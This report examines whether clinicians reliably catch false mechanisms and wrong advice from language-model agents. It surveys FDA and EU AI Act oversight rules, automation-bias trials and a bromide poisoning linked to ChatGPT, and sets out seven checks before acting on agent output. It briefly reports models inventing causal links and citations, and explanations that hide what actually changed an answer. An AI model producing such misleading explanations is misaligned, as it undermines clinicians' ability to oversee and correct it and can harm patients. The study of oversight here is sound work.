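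Agreement between reviewers is stronger evidence when they use different kinds of data. MoAgent's two critics do this, but many targets that were not on record still passed both.

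## Can human review be relied on to catch a false mechanism?

Human review catches some false mechanisms, but it is not safe as the only check. In randomised experiments, doctors made clearly worse decisions when a language model gave them wrong advice, even if they had been trained to look for its errors. Other trials show that language-model advice improves decisions on average, but this does not show that doctors reliably catch wrong advice, because the average depends heavily on how often the advice is right.

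### What US rules assume

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria. The FDA explains them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it revised on 6 January 2026 and replaced with a further version on 29 January. Exempt software must:

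- not analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart trace
- work from medical information, such as test results, guidelines and published studies
- offer recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgement
- enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software flag missing patient data. In one FDA example, a program matches a patient's record to a guideline on kidney failure and lists the treatment options. The doctor can see which guideline the program used and how the patient meets its criteria. The doctor can realistically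 review the program's output because the guideline exists independently of the software.

The criterion concerns what the developer intends and discloses. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis in practice, but it does not set a minimum share of errors that users must catch.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (Cooley, 2026), a law firm analysis, explains that the FDA's 2026 revision moved the subject of automation bias to the fourth criterion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. According to the National Law Review, the FDA also removed most of the language under which software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion. Such software still does not qualify for the exemption, because the FDA now treats it as failing the fourth criterion on the grounds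 that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the advice. The agency's only citation on automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics conference paper, written long before language models gave medical advice.

Some of the guidance would help against invented mechanisms. Software remains a regulated device if it bases a specific diagnostic recommendation on information that can't be traced to well-understood and accepted sources. The same reasoning would probably apply to the earlier agent that sets an enzyme threshold for replacing the HIV drug abacavir, because no accepted source supports the threshold. But the exemption depends on a program's intended use, so a program meant to summarise guidelines could qualify and still invent a causal link in one of its answers, which only the clinician would be in a position to catch.

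The FDA is considering whether generative AI needs different treatment, and on 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it (FDA, 2026). Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to classify such devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if monitoring afterwards is strong. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that this monitoring could include clinicians periodically reviewing a sample of outputs.

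According to MedTech Dive, no medical device currently on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so clinicians who consult a language model are reviewing advice from a product that the FDA has not authorised as a device. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that some provider groups object to carrying this responsibility. They want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them.

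### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, along with accuracy, robustness and information for the organisations that use them (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). Medical software generally counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

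Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Developers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to take effect in August 2027, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, they apply from 2 December 2027.

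The Act goes further than the US exemption by requiring that someone have the authority and the means to intervene. But an overseer who knows about automation bias can still fail to spot a false claim.

### Why an invented mechanism looks like a basis for review

An invented mechanism can satisfy a reviewer because it looks like a real explanation. It links a drug, an enzyme and a disease in the right order and may come with a citation. A doctor who asks "Why this drug?" gets an answer in familiar terms, and if each step sounds plausible, the recommendation seems to have been reviewed.

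"Basis" can also mean either the evidence that supports a recommendation or whatever led the software to produce it. In the kidney example, the guideline is both. A language model's explanation may provide neither, since it can cite evidence that doesn't exist and leave out what influenced the answer. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, its explanation usually didn't mention the hint.

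A good track record doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. Suppose an agent recommends a drug for high blood pressure and says the drug blocks enzyme A, when it actually blocks enzyme B. The patients' blood pressure falls, as predicted. Each success makes the doctor trust the explanation more, although both explanations predict the same result. The error will matter when the doctor treats a patient whose enzyme B works differently.

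Mukundan and colleagues state the problem formally. Let o stand for everything observed and z for the hidden mechanism. Any account of how the two are related, q(z | o), gives a joint probability

p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o).

Summing this probability over all possible mechanisms gives p(o) for any choice of q. Accounts that disagree completely about the mechanism can therefore fit the observations equally well, and more observations of the same kind won't distinguish between them. A reviewer needs a different kind of evidence, such as an experiment that directly measures the effect on enzyme A.

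Mathur and colleagues, whose tests of causal diagrams are described above, argue that confident but wrong answers add to clinicians' work because someone has to check them, and that clinicians under pressure may miss some of the errors. They did not test this, but others have run related experiments.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

The most direct evidence comes from a trial conducted in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations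 for three of the six cases.

Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

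Those averages include the three cases in which the advice was sound. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the adjusted loss in the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a false recommendation was probably even larger.

The comparison group had correct advice, so the trial shows how much worse physicians did with incorrect advice than with correct advice, but not whether they would have done better with none. An earlier simulation with 223 health professionals suggests they might have. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, incorrect AI support lowered accuracy below what participants achieved unaided, although correct support made accurate decisions much more likely.

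Experience helps reviewers catch errors, but not enough to make their review reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each one and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

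| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were about as accurate as the others when the suggestion was right. Experience helped mainly when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time. The suggestions were ratings with no explanation from a language model, so the figures do not apply directly to reviewing a language model's explanations.

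Neither experiment asked doctors to judge a drug mechanism. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can go back to the symptoms or the image, but nothing in the patient's record shows whether a drug inhibits a particular enzyme, so an error about that will probably be harder to detect. Errors were also unusually common in both experiments, affecting half the cases for one group in Pakistan and 30% of the later mammograms. It isn't clear which way this biases the results, because frequent errors may put reviewers on their guard but also give them more chances to be misled.

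### Do explanations help doctors reject wrong advice?

If reviewing a model's reasoning helps doctors catch its errors, they should reject more wrong advice when they can see that reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

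The table shows the results. Where the last column has two figures, the lower one is for cases in which the explanation was correct but the diagnosis was wrong.

| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no help | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63.3% or 80.0% |
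| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. As the last column shows, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists shown the reasoning may have done better overall because GPT-4 was right slightly more often in this format, or because it made them more likely to accept correct diagnoses. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

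The radiologists who received a ranked list of diagnoses were the most likely to follow GPT-4's first choice when it was wrong, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Listing the alternatives may make it look as if somebody has already considered and rejected them.

Whether radiologists followed the advice depended little on whether the explanation was correct and much more on the diagnosis itself. This is the most worrying result for false mechanisms, because an invented causal link that leads to a plausible recommendation might go unnoticed. These figures rest on few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and seven with the ranked list.

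*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reaches a similar conclusion from earlier research, reporting that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check, and a chain of molecular causes is hard to check.

### Why assistance can still improve decisions

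Advice can improve decisions overall even if doctors catch few of its errors. Suppose that correct advice raises the chance of a right decision by g points, wrong advice lowers it by h points, and a share e of the advice is wrong. The average change is

(1 − e) g − e h,

which is positive as long as e is less than g / (g + h). If correct advice adds 10 points and wrong advice takes away 30, doctors benefit on average as long as less than a quarter of the advice is wrong. With 5% wrong, the average gain is 8 points. The patients whose doctors receive the wrong advice are still much worse off.

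In a Spanish experiment reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In about half, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened and displayed possible diagnoses, drawing on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. The doctors could then submit up to three diagnoses. Their lists included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer.

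The researchers also ran the assistant in the background, hidden from the doctors, which gave them a baseline that many studies lack. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of consultations where they could see its suggestion and in 38.8% where they could not. Because hard cases can mislead both doctors and the assistant, the 17-point difference is a better estimate of over-reliance than the 55.8% figure, but it was not statistically significant. By the same logic, some of the radiologists who "followed" GPT-4 in Spitzer's experiment would have made the same mistake alone.

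The doctors without the assistant weren't allowed to look anything up, so the benefit in an ordinary clinic might be smaller. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

Access to a good model does not guarantee better decisions, either. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, those with access had a median score of 76% and those without had 74%, a difference well within the range of chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access missed out on much of what the model could have contributed. Teaching hospital staff to distrust AI may increase such losses while it reduces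 automation bias.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in ordinary care, in which a chatbot called PreA assessed patients before they saw a specialist. To check for over-reliance, the researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which doctors had received its assessments, and did hardly better than chance. They take this as strong evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's conclusions. That is reassuring, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually suggested what the doctors would have decided anyway. The analysis did not measure what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

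The experiments in Pakistan, the United States and Spain used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best models. Newer models that make fewer mistakes should bring a larger average benefit, but lower error rates do not show whether doctors catch more or fewer of the remaining mistakes.

### A poisoning with no reviewer

When patients act alone on a chatbot's answer, nobody else reviews it. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) describe a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced table salt for three months with sodium bromide bought online.

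Bromide builds up in the body and affects the brain. The man's blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, compared with a normal upper limit of 7.3 mg. He became increasingly paranoid, had hallucinations and tried to leave the hospital, and the doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. He recovered with treatment and went home after three weeks.

The physicians could not confirm what the man had read, because they never had access to his ChatGPT conversation. From the timing, they thought he had used a version based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. They suspected that the man's conversation had been about some other use, such as cleaning.

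If they are right, the statement was true in one context and dangerous in another, the same kind of error as applying a result from a laboratory dish to a patient. The physicians considered it very unlikely that a medical expert would have suggested sodium bromide to someone seeking a salt substitute. A pharmacist would probably have caught the error in a short conversation. Reviewers are most useful against errors like this one, which contradict something every professional knows, and less useful against a false claim about an obscure enzyme.

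The FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device even if similar software for clinicians would be exempt. As Applied Clinical Trials explains, the August discussion paper raises the possibility of stricter controls on generative AI for patients, who are less able to recognise its errors.

### What makes review more effective

Five measures could make review better at catching false mechanisms. The evidence for them is uneven.

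| Measure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the advice | Tested on X-ray reading, with mixed results |
| Open the source for each causal link | Proposed |
| Match the reviewer's expertise to the claim | Indirect support from comparisons by experience |
| Allow enough time | Mostly argued, with little direct testing |
| Plant errors to measure detection | Established in experiments, proposed for routine use |

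Reviewers who commit to a view before seeing advice have something to compare it with. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the tool's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an answer first therefore protects against bad advice partly by making reviewers less likely to accept any advice.

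That drawback may be acceptable for mechanisms, because rejecting a proposal usually means only that someone must look for more evidence. Before opening an agent's report, a pharmacologist could write down which enzyme the drug should act on and in which direction. For a new mechanism, the reviewer may have no expectation but can still write down what kind of experiment would be convincing.

The obvious way to check whether a citation supports a claim is to open the source for each link. In *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) propose that clinicians treat verification as mandatory. In one of their hypothetical examples, a team of cancer specialists uses a model to suggest treatments for a rare tumour, then checks any interesting suggestion against the original papers, trial databases and other experts' views before considering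 it. In another, a resident skims a discharge summary, misses that the model has listed a discontinued drug as current, and signs it. Moëll and Sand Aronsson did not test whether their rules reduce errors. Most people who described their habits in the hallucination survey said they already check, but nobody measured how thoroughly.

Clinicians often do not have time to check a mechanism. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 spent an average of 519 seconds (under nine minutes) on each case. If it takes five minutes to find and read the relevant part of a paper, checking the citations alone for a chain of five links takes 25 minutes. A clinician with a patient waiting will check one or two links at best. It makes more sense to have somebody review a mechanism or rule once, without time pressure, before clinicians use it. Review is also faster when the agent quotes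 the exact sentence behind each link, as PharmaSwarm's literature agent does.

The right reviewer depends on the claim. The mammogram experiment supports using experienced reviewers, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that trainees and non-specialists agree more often with incorrect AI output, but neither finding comes from a trial that assigned reviewers by expertise. One causal chain may also require expertise in several fields. A virologist can judge whether a drug blocks a viral enzyme, but a pharmacologist is better placed to judge whether enough of the drug reaches the infected cells, and neither is necessarily the right person to assess a statistical threshold in a clinical rule. Even well-matched reviewers can disagree, as the experts in the HIV study did, so one reviewer's approval is weak evidence for a difficult causal claim.

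Planting errors is the only one of the five measures that shows how well review is working. The experiments in Pakistan and with mammograms both used it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a version that tests explanations separately from advice. Clinicians first chose an insulin dose unaided, then saw the software's dose, and then saw the dose with an explanation that the researchers had secretly scrambled. Experts had checked that none of the scrambled explanations described a rare but real situation. Anyone who plants false mechanisms needs a similar check, since a "false" link may be true.

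A hospital or research group could do this routinely by adding known false links to some of the reports its reviewers receive, and removing them before anyone acts on the reports. Suppose that the reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors. Their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 85%. In the earlier illustration, an agent that is right about each link 90% of the time produces a false link in 41% of its five-link chains. If reviewers approve every correct chain and catch 70% of the flawed ones, the share of approved chains that are still flawed is

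(0.41 × 0.30) / (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.30) ≈ 17%.

Review would have removed most of the flawed chains, but about one in six approved chains would still contain a false link. Twenty planted errors are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, so the true share could be between about 9% and 27%. Reviewers may also be more alert if they know about the test. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, such as a reversed sign or a genuine paper that doesn't support the claim, because a reviewer who catches crude inventions may still miss these subtler errors.

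## What should be checked before an agent's output informs treatment?

Before an agent's output informs treatment, people should split it into single claims, check their sources, look for evidence against them, test them on new data and grade all the evidence together. A rule that will apply to many patients also needs testing in the hospitals that will use it, and monitoring afterwards.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses | Who does it |
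|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the output into single claims | Steps without evidence; results moved between tissues, doses or patients | Whether any claim is true | The agent drafts, a pharmacologist corrects |
| 2. Check each source | Invented, retracted or misread papers | Accurately cited papers that are wrong | Software, then a subject expert |
| 3. Search for contrary evidence | Failed trials, contraindications, interactions | Harms nobody has studied or reported | A medical librarian and a pharmacist |
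| 4. Test on independent data | False links; effects too small to matter | Differences between patients that nobody recorded | Laboratory scientists or epidemiologists |
| 5. Grade the evidence | Too much confidence in thin or indirect evidence | Whether a hospital can apply the rule correctly | A guideline panel |
| 6. Validate the rule, run it silently, test its effect | Rules that fail in a new hospital or do not help | Rare or slow harms | Hospital data staff and trial investigators |
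| 7. Monitor and withdraw | Changes in patients, laboratory methods or evidence | Harms that look like the disease itself | A named owner and a hospital committee |

A hypothetical example shows where an agent's proposal can fail. Suppose an agent proposes a rule that patients with chronic kidney disease should get drug D when marker B exceeds 50 units. B is a protein in the blood, and D is an arthritis drug that lowers it. The agent reasons that B scars the kidneys, so lowering it should delay kidney failure.

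### 1. Split the output into single claims

The one-sentence rule depends on at least four causal claims. For each claim, a reviewer writes down the direction of the effect and the tissue, dose and population the evidence comes from.

| Claim | Tissue | Dose | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| More B causes more scarring | Mouse kidney cells | Ten times the level in patients' blood | None |
| D lowers B | Blood | Standard arthritis dose | Arthritis patients with healthy kidneys |
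| D delays kidney failure | No evidence offered | – | – |
| D does more good than harm above 50 units, but not below | No evidence offered | – | – |

The agent has offered evidence for the first two claims, but patients need the last two to be true. An agent can draft this table, but a pharmacologist should correct it, because an agent that overlooked a step in its reasoning may overlook it again.

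Mukundan and colleagues propose a document called a Validity Case that starts the same way. An institution states the exact claim that justifies a decision, supplies the evidence for it and explains where the claim stops applying.

### 2. Check that each source exists and supports its claim

Software can confirm that a paper exists and check whether a journal has retracted it. Someone who knows the subject then has to read the relevant passage.

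In the example, the agent also cites a real study in which patients with more B lost kidney function faster. But failing kidneys remove many proteins from the blood more slowly, so a high level of B could be a result of the disease. The study supports only an association, so the claim about scarring still depends on evidence from mouse cells and an unrealistic dose.

Agents can do some of the checking. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a 2026 review of AI measurements of plaque in the heart's arteries, used agents to check numbers and citations against the source records. For studies added during revision, two agent sessions extracted the data without seeing each other's work, and a third settled factual disagreements by returning to the source. This should catch careless errors, but all three sessions used Claude Opus 5.5, so they could have misread the same passage in the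 same way.

### 3. Search for contrary evidence, contraindications and interactions

An agent can cite its sources accurately and still leave out studies that refute its claim. The search has to include trial registries and regulators' reviews, because researchers often do not publish failed trials. Turner and colleagues (2008) followed up 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. The agency considered 38 positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals published only three as negative and 11 in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result. They did not publish the remaining 22. An agent that read only the journals would have concluded that nearly every trial had succeeded.

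A search on drug D turns up a small registered trial in patients with kidney disease that stopped early because D seemed to make no difference. The drug's label shows two more problems. The kidneys remove D from the body, so the standard dose would build up in these patients, and a lower dose might not reduce B enough. D also raises potassium, as do some blood-pressure drugs that many kidney patients take, and too much potassium can stop the heart. A pharmacist would probably find both problems on the label within minutes.

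The plaque review also shows how to estimate what a search has missed. After an agent had passed over 1,280 records, a second session screened them again and flagged 125. A third session, without access to the second's decisions, assessed those 125 and a random sample of 50 that the second had rejected. Even if none of the 50 is relevant, up to about 6% of the remaining rejected records could be. A larger sample would narrow that range.

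### 4. Test the claim on independent data

The next test should use data that neither the agent nor its sources have used. Laboratory scientists could test the claim about scarring by exposing human kidney cells to B at the concentration found in patients. Only a randomised trial could show convincingly that D delays kidney failure, but D is already on sale, so patient records may give a quicker, less certain answer.

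Epidemiologists get that answer through target trial emulation, a method Hernán and Robins described in 2016. They write the protocol of the randomised trial they would like to run, then reproduce each part as closely as the records allow.

| Part of the protocol | Trial they would like to run | Emulation in patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with kidney disease and arthritis who have never taken D or E | The same, judged from diagnoses and past prescriptions |
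| Treatments | Start D, or start another arthritis drug, E | First prescription for D or E |
| Assignment | Chance | Doctors' choice, adjusted for age, kidney function and other recorded differences |
| Start of follow-up | Day of assignment | Day of first prescription |
| Outcome | Kidney failure within three years | The same, from the records |
| Analysis | By assigned drug | By first drug prescribed |

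A study's result can depend on when follow-up starts. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease that D does not affect. In the first six months, 100 die. Half of the 900 survivors then start D, and 10% of each half die in the next six months. If a researcher counts everyone from diagnosis, the death rate is 10% among patients who took D (45 of 450) and 26% among those who did not (145 of 550). D seems to prevent more than half of the deaths, but only because patients had to survive six months to receive it. If follow-up starts at six months for both groups, the death rate is 10% in each.

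Mistakes like this have misled researchers about real drugs. Several studies of patient records suggested that statins greatly reduce the risk of cancer, although randomised trials had found no such effect. Dickerman and colleagues (2019) used the records of 733,804 British adults to emulate a trial and found almost no difference in cancer over ten years. When they applied the earlier methods to the same records, statins again appeared to greatly reduce the risk.

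Emulation cannot remove differences that nobody recorded. Mukundan and colleagues give the standard formula for the resulting error. If an omitted factor, X₂, affects the outcome, then

estimated effect − true effect = β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁),

where X₁ is the treatment and β₂ is the effect of the omitted factor. When the treatment is simply one drug or another, the fraction equals the difference in the average of X₂ between the two groups. Suppose frailty adds ten percentage points to the risk of kidney failure, and doctors avoid giving D to frail patients, so that 20% of those on D are frail and 40% of those on E. The error is 10 × (0.2 − 0.4) = −2 points. If the emulation finds kidney failure in 18% of patients on D and 20% on E, frailty alone could explain the whole difference.

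Trial emulation works better when the records can closely match the trial. Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) emulated 32 randomised trials in insurance records. The correlation between the emulated and original results was 0.93 for the 16 trials they could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16. An agent can write the code for an emulation, but an epidemiologist should settle the protocol before anybody sees the results. International guidance on planning such studies, ICH M14, became final in March 2026, according to the FDA's *newly added guidance documents*. It covers studies of a medicine's safety, not its effectiveness.

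### 5. Grade the whole body of evidence

Most guideline panels now use GRADE, a system for rating how certain they can be about a treatment's effect on each outcome. The four ratings are high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from patient records usually starts at low. The panel lowers the rating if:

- the studies have a serious risk of bias
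- their results disagree
- they tested different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in question
- their estimates are imprecise
- unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished.

Under the GRADE system, reviewers can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it. A plausible mechanism alone does not raise the rating.

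For drug D, the evidence from the emulation starts at low certainty. It falls to very low because every patient also had arthritis and the two-point difference could be due to chance. The small trial was randomised, but it had too few patients to be conclusive, and its result did not favour D. The findings in mouse cells are too far removed from patients to help. A panel would have little reason to recommend D outside a trial.

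The panel should rate the studies but not the agent's report, which summarises them and adds no evidence. GRADE relies on judgement, so two panels can rate the same studies differently. A rating for D does not show whether a hospital's own laboratory can measure B reliably.

### 6. Validate the rule, run it silently, then test its effect

Suppose a larger trial later finds that D delays kidney failure in patients whose B exceeds 50 units. This finding supports using the drug in those patients but does not validate the 50-unit threshold. If the trial enrolled nobody below 50, it cannot show whether patients below that level would benefit just as much.

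Researchers had this problem with statins and the inflammation marker C-reactive protein. The JUPITER trial (Ridker and colleagues, 2008) gave rosuvastatin or a placebo to 17,802 people with C-reactive protein of at least 2 mg per litre. Rosuvastatin reduced major cardiovascular events by 44%, which seemed to justify using the marker to choose patients. The Heart Protection Study Collaborative Group (2011) then analysed a trial of simvastatin in 20,536 people with high and low levels of the marker, and found that the drug reduced the risk by a similar proportion whatever the level. To validate the rule for drug D, investigators would have to compare D's effect above and below 50 units, in patients from places not used to choose the threshold.

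The hospital then tests the rule silently, applying it to current patients and storing the results without showing them to clinicians. Kwong and colleagues (2022) did this with a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent test. The infants' ages and the image format had changed, among other things. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests.

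For the rule about drug D, a silent run might show that the new hospital's test for B reads 20% too high, so a patient whose true level is 42 would receive the drug. The run might also show that the rule selects patients on dialysis, whose kidneys have already failed.

Ordinary code, rather than a language model, should apply the finished rule. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes an experiment by Goodell and colleagues on clinical calculations. Giving agents a purpose-built calculator for each task cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents and from 88% to 16% for Llama-based ones.

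An impact trial is needed to find out how doctors respond to the rule and whether patients do better, because a silent run cannot show either. In such a trial, patients, wards or hospitals are randomly assigned to care with or without the rule. Wilson and colleagues (2021) ran one in six US hospitals, testing alerts that applied a standard definition of acute kidney injury to 6,030 patients. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts had died, needed dialysis or got worse, compared with 20.9% of those without. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients died with alerts and 8.6% without. Nobody has clearly explained that difference, and it could be partly chance, but it shows why a correct alert still needs a trial.

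Such trials have to be large. For 80% power at the usual significance level, the number of patients in each group is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the risks without and with the rule. If the rule cuts kidney failure from 20% to 16%, a trial needs about 1,440 patients per group. If doctors follow the rule only half the time, the difference shrinks to two points and the trial needs about 6,000 per group. Few medical agents have come this far. *AI agents in clinical practice*, an evidence map from 2026, sorts them into four tiers, and the highest requires a randomised or similarly controlled study of outcomes that matter to patients.

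### 7. Monitor the rule and withdraw it when the evidence changes

A rule can become harmful even if nobody edits it. Suppose a rule recommends treatment D, which prevents four kidney failures per 100 patients and causes three cases of dangerously high potassium. A new drug then becomes standard treatment and halves the risk of kidney failure. If D prevents the same proportion of the remaining failures, it now prevents two per 100 but still causes three cases of high potassium.

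The hospital should therefore make someone responsible for the rule. That person tracks how often the rule applies, how often doctors override it, what happens to the patients, and any change in the test for B. The rule should also expire on a set date unless a committee renews it. Mukundan and colleagues add that when the evidence no longer supports a claim, the institution should also reconsider the decisions it has already made based on it. For drug D, that means contacting the patients still taking it.

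Regulators have withdrawn a treatment quickly when they were watching for results. The FDA authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine for hospital patients with COVID-19 in March 2020 and revoked the authorisation in June, ten days after the RECOVERY trial investigators announced that the drug had not reduced deaths.

Monitoring is poor at finding rare harms. If D causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, a hospital has to treat about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and staff may attribute that case to something else. Harms that resemble the disease are even harder to notice, because once every eligible patient gets D, the hospital has no comparison group of similar patients who did not get it.

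### Which checks suit which use?

| Use of the output | Checks before acting | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A research idea | 1 to 3, followed by an experiment as check 4 | The research team |
| A question about one patient | 1 to 3 for the claims the decision depends on, plus any existing GRADE rating | The clinician, with a pharmacist |
| A standing rule in a hospital system | All seven | A hospital committee |

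The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) offers a principle for scaling checks to risk. It bases the risk of using a model on model influence (how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how serious a wrong decision would be).

In one of its examples, a model alone decides which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. The model's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In another, a model inspects how full vials of an injectable drug are. A wrong decision could lead to dosing errors, but staff also measure a sample from every batch, so the model has less influence and the overall risk is medium.

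By the same logic, the proposal about drug D carries little risk if a researcher uses it to choose a cell experiment, but a great deal if software uses it to order the drug automatically. If a doctor must approve each order but usually just clicks "accept", the hospital should still treat the orders as automatic.

### TRIPOD-LLM, DECIDE-AI and the FDA framework

Three published standards cover parts of this sequence. None of them sets a level of performance that makes an output safe to use.

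| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Reports of studies that develop or test language models, mainly checks 4 and 6 | Published January 2025, designed for regular updates |
| DECIDE-AI | Reports of small, early tests in live care, within check 6 | Published May 2022 |
| FDA credibility framework | AI that produces evidence for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality | Draft since January 2025 |

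*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of 19 items and 50 sub-items; 32 of the sub-items apply to every study. Researchers should report the model's version, the dates of the text used to develop and test it, how they designed the prompts, and how closely the human assessors agreed. If they test the model in patient care, they should also explain how much human oversight it has and what happens when input data are missing. A study can satisfy every item and still show that a model performs badly. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) provides a second international checklist for similar studies.

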